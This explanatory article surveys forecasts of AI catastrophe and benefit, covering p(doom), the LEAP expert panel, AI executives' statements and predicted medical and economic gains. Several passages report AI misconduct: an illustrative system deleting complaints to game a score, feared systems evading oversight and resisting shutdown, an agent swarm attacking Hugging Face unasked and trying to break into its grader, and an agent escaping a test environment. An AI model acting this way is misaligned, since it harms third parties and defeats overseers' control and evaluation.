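# Expert and executive predictions of catastrophic and beneficial outcomes from advanced AI

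## Who makes predictions about advanced AI, and in what terms?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming, planning and proving theorems. Company executives, computer scientists, economists and experienced forecasters publicly predict where AI will lead. They have said that it could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and also that it could kill most of humanity or leave people with no say in their own future. Their predictions often include numbers, which are hard to compare because people often use the same word to mean different things.

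### The basic terms

*Advanced AI* means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people at most mental work, including systems nobody has built yet. A single program that could draft contracts, repair software and read X-rays as well as professionals do would be much of the way to meeting this definition. A chess program would not qualify, however well it plays, because it does only one kind of mental work.

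*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that does most or all mental work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asked researchers about a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI much more strictly, as a system on public sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI accountant as good as the average accountant would meet Müller and Bostrom's standard for accountancy but fall well short of the institute's.

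*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people at almost all mental tasks. Chess programs already beat every human player, and a superintelligence would be as far ahead of people in physics, law, business and persuasion.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Suppose a firm tells an AI system to raise its customer-satisfaction score, and the system does so by deleting complaints. The system is misaligned, but the firm has not yet lost control of it, because the firm can still switch it off. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the feared case, in which a powerful system evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down.

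*Catastrophe* means harm on a very large scale, and each study sets its own threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines it as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, which is more than 800 million people at today's population. The same survey has a separate question about a much smaller "harm event", with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A headline about experts expecting an AI disaster could refer to either.

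An *existential catastrophe* is either human extinction or disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. An engineered plague that killed one person in eight would pass the institute's threshold, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild. A world in which machines permanently took every important decision would be one, even if nobody died and everyone lived comfortably.

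*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term borrows the notation p(x), which means the probability of x. People use it in different ways. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently meant the chance of AI killing everyone at any point in the indefinite future, and that many people extended the term to nuclear war and climate change.

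### Capabilities, effects and outcomes

Even when people agree on terms, they often confuse three kinds of prediction. A capability forecast concerns what AI will be able to do and when, and one with a date is called a *timeline*. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel (half the experts gave higher figures, half lower) saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the midpoint estimate for when this would happen, if it did. An effect forecast concerns what follows once people use the technology. For example, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. The third kind is the probability of a very good or very bad outcome for humanity, of which p(doom) is the best-known example.

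A forecaster can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about its effects. For example, an AI system that could do a radiologist's whole job would change little in a country whose regulators kept it out of hospitals. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about the economic consequences mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagreed about the pace of progress.

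Many outcome probabilities are also *conditional forecasts*, which apply only if something else happens first. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's risk survey gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid by 2030, and 2% if it is slow.

### The people who predict

The heads of the leading AI companies attract the most attention. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of xAI. They see new systems before the public does, and they also stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on what people believe about those systems.

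Researchers inside these companies share the early view, and some are now blunter than their employers. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", Axios reported. The best-known voices outside the companies are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks used in today's systems, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

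Murphy and colleagues use the term *superforecasters* for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or who later proved highly accurate on a public forecasting site. They earned their record of accuracy mostly on geopolitical questions that could be answered a short time later. Nobody has yet been able to test whether their skill carries over to predictions about AI in 2050.

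Economists mostly forecast AI's effects on growth, wages and jobs. Their forecasts vary widely. At the low end, according to Murphy and colleagues, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to bring little more than a modest rise in productivity.

Sceptics come from more than one profession and doubt different things. Some doubt that AI will soon get much better, while others accept that progress will be fast but doubt that it will lead to disaster. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for computing with Hinton and Bengio and now heads the company AMI Labs, calls any p(doom) a wild guess and thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

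### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

For a long time anyone who wanted to compare these groups had to set an executive's interview beside a professor's survey answer. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, puts the same questions to most of them. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that studies forecasting methods, began it in June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. Each month the panelists answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. Written criteria set out in advance what will count as a correct answer, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy on top of a fee (for experts, $2,000 for a full year). By November 2025 the panel looked like this:

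| Group | People | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors; 10 are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| AI policy specialists | 119 | Most work for think tanks and research groups such as Brookings, RAND and Epoch AI |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Forecasters with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments |
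| US public | 1,400 | Mostly people who had taken part in the institute's earlier studies |

The 339 people in the first four rows are the "experts" whose median the institute reports. Murphy and colleagues looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. They listed about 4,000 people across the four fields, 280 of whom completed a survey. Panelists could also recommend others.

The people who accepted the invitation differed somewhat from those invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. These ties were defined broadly, to include anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had ever received funding from the movement. Staff of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. When the researchers gave less weight to over-represented groups and more to under-represented ones,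 the main results barely changed. This weighting can't correct for any difference in views between the few lab employees who answered and their colleagues who did not.

### From Turing to the 2025 statement

People have worried about losing control of AI since the field began. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 talk that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how this might happen. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion"; the usual term now is *recursive self-improvement*. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed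 to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Müller and Bostrom trace the earliest survey of researchers to Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, who polled 67 British and American computer scientists around 1972. Of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those voting said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Two polls taken at meetings on the subject, in 2009 and 2011, reached 21 and 35 people.

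Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 received 170 responses from about 550 invitations. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. But two of the four groups surveyed had attended conferences that they organised or hosted, and those groups responded at far higher rates than the other two.

The phrase "p(doom)" seems to date from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler was writing about the end of the world in general, and asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), suggesting attention-seeking as one answer. The term stayed among forum members and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and, according to The Conversation's *AI is an existential threat*, executives and safety researchers began giving their own figures to the press.

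On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then an academic at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a letter so that more people could agree to it. The preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* gives another reason for keeping it short, that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders had not; LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so someone who thought the risk was 1% and someone who thought it was 90% could both honestly sign it.

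The Statement on Superintelligence went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. More than 700 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released it on 22 October 2025, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists other signatories ranging from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, including Acemoglu, who supports the ban despite his low expectations of AI's effect on productivity. It lists no head of a leading AI company.

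### The same people, both extremes

Experts do not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists about advanced AI. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that human-level machines would one day exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents put 24% on "extremely good", 18% on existential catastrophe, and only 17% on "more or less neutral". The average for catastrophe was 24% among respondents from the AGI conferences and 8% among the most-cited AI researchers. These averages could also come from separate groups of optimists and pessimists.

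Hassabis and Amodei, who both head AI companies, signed the extinction warning but have also described large potential benefits. Hassabis has said that AI may one day help to cure all disease. Amodei has written of a "dream scenario" in which poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year, and he puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at between 10% and 25%.

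## What do the heads of AI companies say will happen?

The heads of the leading AI companies describe similar benefits: cures for major diseases, fast economic growth, and machines that do much of the work people do now. They disagree more about dates and the chance of disaster, and two of the four in this table will not give a number.

| Person | Hope | Fear | Chance of disaster | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
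| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Cures for most major diseases in 5–10 years | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | 25% (September 2025) | "Powerful AI" possibly by 2027 (said in January 2026) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s | Loss of control; too much power in a few hands | Gives none | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 (said in October 2025) |
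| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An end to all disease | Misuse; loss of control | Gives none, but says it is above zero | 50% chance of AGI by 2030 (said in January 2026) |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Such abundance that work becomes optional | Annihilation | 10–20% | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2026 or 2027 (said in January 2026) |

The heads of the four biggest AI labs now all say that AI should advance more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026.

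### Dario Amodei

Amodei started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, hoping it would speed up the search for treatments. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrived, which he thought could happen as early as 2026.

Amodei (2026) repeated his definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a second long essay, this time about the dangers. He defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition sets a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful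 AI could be as little as one to two years away, though possibly much further, which moved his earliest date from 2026 to 2027.

His range of 10% to 25% comes from a 2023 podcast, where he was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That is the top of his earlier range, but it doesn't show that he had become more worried, because the two phrases may not cover the same events. For example, a lasting worldwide dictatorship would surely count as things going really badly, but he may not have had it in mind in 2023.

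According to Semafor, Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* covers three main dangers: AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. Amodei wrote that he did not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood" about any of them. He asked for limited rules, such as requiring companies to disclose more about their models, and said that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the remedies more valuable than the warnings.

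By September Amodei thought he had such evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack these targets. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them, and some sacrificed themselves for the group.

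The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried about the same behaviour in more capable agents. He warned that a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet 6 to 12 months later, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. That puts the danger between March and September 2027. Damage on this scale would count as a "harm event" in the Forecasting Research Institute's risk survey, but not as a catastrophe. His warning depends on capabilities continuing to grow quickly and agents staying as badly aligned as the ones in July. He gave no probability for either condition.

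He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

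Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

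On 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI that improves AI. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, the legislation would let the government block training or releases, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Even if building a model took no time, that wait would allow only about four to six generations a year.

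The new Congress may be more receptive. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and their leaders have called for a bill, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those anyone can download and strip of safeguards. By contrast, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) criticised the September essay, in which Amodei admits that researchers understand only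 "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

The November essay also contains Amodei's clearest statement about probabilities. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make it very small. This is compatible with his 25% estimate. If, to use invented figures, careful development carried a 5% risk and reckless development 45%, and both were equally likely, the overall risk would be 25%. But Amodei has never published such a breakdown, so readers can't tell how much he thinks his proposals would reduce the risk.

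### Sam Altman

Altman's gravest statements are his oldest. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Later that year he told an audience that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be great companies. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*, reads the remark as summing up Altman's two sides. The remark sounds like a joke and is not good evidence that he put the probability above 50%, but the blog post was serious. In January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Altman said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

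Altman's blog post of June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity*, was much more cheerful. He wrote that humanity had passed the event horizon, or point of no return, and that AI's take-off had started. He expected systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026, and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. He predicted that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s, and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote little about the dangers. He proposed first solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country held too much of it. In October 2025 he set OpenAI a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

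By September 2026, Sam Altman was warning that AI could go very badly in two ways. People could lose control of it, or it could give one person, company or country enormous power. In a post quoted in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026), he described a "narrow middle path" between the two dangers. The path is narrow because measures against one danger can worsen the other. For example, letting a single trusted company build superintelligence would make the work easier to supervise but would leave that company with enormous power.

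Altman still refuses to give a probability. In July 2026 he said that AI probably would not kill everyone (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). When an interviewer asked in September whether the chance of extinction was 10%, he replied that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026). He told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would pause or stop development whatever his investors thought (*Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, 2026). Taken literally, rejecting any gamble would rule out building anything with even a tiny chance of causing extinction. He presumably means that the risk must be very low, but without a number nobody outside OpenAI can say when the company should stop.

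OpenAI's proposal of 30 November has the same gap. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, asked all leading labs to agree on limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty for breaking the rules.

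In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman treated alignment as the problem to solve before spreading superintelligence widely. He and Brockman have since gone further, writing that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Both think handing control to AI would be a terrible idea, but they differ over the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

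### Demis Hassabis and the Davos exchange

Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. His largest hopes for AI are in medicine. In April 2025 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that an end to all disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. His two main fears are that people will misuse AI and that developers will lose control of systems that act on their own.

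Like Altman, he refuses to state a p(doom), but for a different reason. In a 2025 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that a number would imply a precision nobody has. He did call the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably too large to neglect, and concluded that developers should proceed with cautious optimism. Developers can reasonably choose to be cautious without calculating the odds, but his position leaves open how much caution the risk calls for. A 1% risk would justify very different policies from a 30% risk.

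On stage with Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei stood by his prediction that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything people can do at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. He expected this progress to come from recursive self-improvement, because models were getting good at programming and AI research. Some of Anthropic's engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be 6 to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish.

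Hassabis kept to his estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all human mental abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He accepted that AI would progress quickly in programming and mathematics, because a computer can check whether a program runs or a proof holds. He expected progress in natural science to take longer, because a chemist may have to make a compound to find out whether a prediction is right. He also thought AI still could not come up with the right question or theory.

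The two men disagreed mainly about how far recursive self-improvement can go. Amodei's earlier dates are plausible if the process can run without waiting for people or laboratory experiments, but Hassabis's later date fits better if it keeps running into steps that are slow or hard to check. Both said they would prefer slower progress because it would give society more time to prepare. In September, Amodei reported that AI's growing ability to build AI had sped up progress. This supports his view, but it doesn't show whether the process can run without people.

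In November Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

### Elon Musk

Musk began warning about AI before the other three did. In 2014 he compared developing it to summoning a demon. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI.

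In 2024 Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% to 20%, and said the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was 20%. Shontell still gave Musk's range as 10% to 20% in September 2026, so his stated view has hardly changed in two years of very fast progress. He has not explained how he arrives at these figures, which are best read as a judgment that disaster is unlikely but far from negligible.

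Elon Musk's predicted dates are among the earliest of any executive's. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be smarter than any person by the end of the year, and no later than 2027, and smarter than all of humanity combined by about 2030 or 2031. He has also predicted that work will become optional within 10 to 20 years.

### Leaders who play down extinction

Other executives either rarely talk about extinction or object when people do. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2017 that spreading doomsday scenarios was "pretty irresponsible". In a July 2025 letter, he wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and promised everyone a personal version to help them pursue their own goals. He acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download, but he did not discuss extinction.

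Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. In January 2026 he complained that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with an end-of-the-world story. He argued that fear discourages the investment that would make AI safer. But most of the money goes into making AI more capable, which weakens his argument.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, doubts some of the larger claims about AI's capabilities. In February 2025 he dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI as "benchmark hacking", and said the real test would be economic growth of 10% a year. He also thought society would not allow companies to deploy AI unless a person took legal responsibility for it. Such responsibility gives companies a strong reason to be careful, but offers little protection against an AI system that has already escaped its owner's control. VandeHei and Allen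 report that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, now says "there is no path forward without regulation".

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, takes a position between the two camps. When Fridman asked him about p(doom) in June 2025, he said that the underlying risk was "pretty high" but that he was optimistic because humanity would rally more strongly to prevent disaster as the risk grew. People do respond to danger, and a forecast that ignores their response will be too high. But this would work only if the danger became obvious while there was still time to act, and if rivals agreed on what to do. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call to slow down, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Pichai's prediction could also fail because people believe it and leave others to act.

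### Why build it?

Some leaders of AI companies think their product might kill everyone. The oldest reason they give for building it is that somebody else would build it anyway. In a May 2015 email to Musk that later came out in court, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Amodei now makes a similar argument about countries. He writes that if careful companies in democracies don't build AI, authoritarian powers will end up with it.

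This is probably true of any one company acting alone. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on. But every company can make the same argument, and together they produce the race that each gives as its reason for taking part. The remedy for this kind of problem is an agreement that binds everyone. Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Verification matters most here, because the argument would be much weaker if governments could reliably check what is happening in one another's data centres.

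Amodei gives a second reason, that careful developers should be among the leaders because others will copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits who chose it for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes the main difficulty, that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

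The industry's history suggests that this difficulty is serious. Altman and Musk set up OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google with AI, Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more cautious company, and Musk started xAI as an alternative to both. Each new company that promised to be more responsible also became another competitor. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that commercial competition is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

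OpenAI and Anthropic have given up some speed in a close race. OpenAI said in its November post that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main stage of training its next model by six weeks. But six weeks is a small fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. VandeHei and Allen also report that many employees at both companies believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely.

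The third reason is that the benefits justify the risk. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and who himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI, and point to new treatments and stronger defences against cyberattacks.

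If AI will save lives, delaying it means that some people die who could have been saved, but a delay could also save lives by lowering the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, and one per cent of the world's population is more than 80 million people. So even if advanced AI would prevent every death, which is far more than anyone promises, waiting a year would save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. This holds even without counting future generations. If waiting did not lower the risk, it would only lose lives. Amodei thinks that it would lower the risk a great deal, so his own beliefs support slowing down more strongly than building quickly.

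These calculations also leave out consent. A patient can choose to risk a dangerous operation for the chance of a cure, but most of the people whose lives AI might save or end have never had a say in whether companies should build it. Amodei partly agrees, writing that society must have a say in how people use the technology and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate.

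## How large are the predicted benefits, and how would they come about?

Many of the largest predicted benefits of advanced AI depend on the idea that AI could do research far faster than people can. Faster research would bring better medicine and cheaper ways of producing things, so people would live longer and earn more. Forecasters who assume rapid AI progress also expect large gains, but smaller and slower ones than some AI executives describe.

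### How AI could speed up research

Outstanding researchers are scarce, and each takes decades to train. But once a company has built an AI system as good as the best of them, it can run millions of copies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes these copies as virtual biologists that would design experiments, invent new methods, and direct robots or human staff in the laboratory.

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Many are new ways of measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks most of them don't depend on one another, so different groups of AI copies could work on many at once. He guesses that discoveries would come at least ten times as fast, which would compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

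His evidence comes from the history of biology. A tiny number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters a great deal. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.

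Both observations have other explanations. A scientist who makes one famous discovery gets more funding and better students, which help with the next one. CRISPR looks obvious only in hindsight, because biologists in the 1980s knew many odd facts about bacteria and couldn't tell which would matter. Smarter researchers might have picked the right one sooner, but nobody knows how much sooner.

New treatments must then get through clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds only a few months of life, researchers need a large trial to detect the benefit. Very effective treatments move faster, and the mRNA vaccines for COVID won approval in nine months. But in a pandemic, people in a trial catch the disease quickly, so researchers soon see whether a vaccine protects them. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's, researchers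 would have to wait years for healthy people to fall ill.

If everything goes right, Amodei thinks that within 5 to 10 years of "powerful AI" arriving, medicine could:

- prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases
- cut cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more
- prevent Alzheimer's and most genetic diseases
- cure most mental illness
- double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

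He says that the list of medical advances follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in the details.

### What would slow it down

Amodei acknowledges five limits on what intelligence alone can achieve. Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Data may be missing. Even very clever physicists, for example, can't choose between some theories without a bigger particle accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow the use of new inventions, and the laws of physics make some things impossible.

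Waiting for experimental results limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop, five of them spent thinking and five waiting for results from cells, animals and patients. AI that did all the thinking instantly would only halve the total. To develop the treatment in one year, it would also have to cut the waiting from five years to one.

Amodei argues that AI could run many projects at once, so far more would finish each year even if each still took years. But when one discovery depends on another, the delays add up, so he doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year. The delays are especially long for ageing, because a drug's effect might take decades to appear. Amodei thinks researchers would need reliable early measures of ageing to test such drugs quickly, so a lifespan of 150 is among his least secure predictions.

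Other readers think Amodei expects too little. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he describes AI about as clever as the best people but much faster, and gives no reason why progress should stop there. Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter, but thinks limits other than intelligence would increasingly determine how fast science advances.

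He is more optimistic about medicine than about other fields, because once a drug exists, doctors and patients generally use it. That is less true in poor countries, where many people still die of diseases that doctors know how to treat.

### What the forecasting panel expects for health

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) addressed these questions in its tenth survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results. The forecasts are conditional on how fast AI progresses by 2030.

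Karger and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, used scenarios with the same names in their survey of economic effects. In their slow scenario, AI can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In their rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. Both scenarios describe what AI can do, which may be well ahead of what people use it for.

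About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median LEAP expert expects 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, a difference of more than a million deaths in that year. Many panelists doubted that drugs discovered by AI would be the main cause of a decline in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep death rates high. Several thought AI could help more by reducing poverty.

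The panel also forecast US life expectancy, the average number of years a newborn would live if death rates at each age stayed the same. It was 79 years in 2023, and the median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. The rapid-progress forecast is a gain of 16 years, only slightly more than the 13 years gained between 1946 and 2023, an equally long period. Many panelists thought richer Americans would benefit most.

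Panelists did not expect people to feel much happier. In the Gallup World Poll, people around the world rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average was 5.44 in 2025. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI advanced. Panelists noted that the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 had barely moved the average, and some feared that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose. But AI could still bring benefits that the average doesn't capture. Someone who lives ten years longer and rates life 5.4 throughout has gained ten years, although the average stays the same.

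Economic statistics could miss some benefits too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much money US adults who use chatbots would need, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median answer was about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. These figures are far higher than most subscription prices. A minority of heavy users pull the average up, so the typical user would probably accept much less.

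### How much faster the economy could grow

Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. The median LEAP expert expects 5% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. An economy that starts at $100 would reach $164 after 25 years of 2% growth, or $339 after 25 years of 5% growth. But the forecast is only for growth in 2050. If growth rose steadily from 2% to 5% over the 25 years, the economy would reach about $236.

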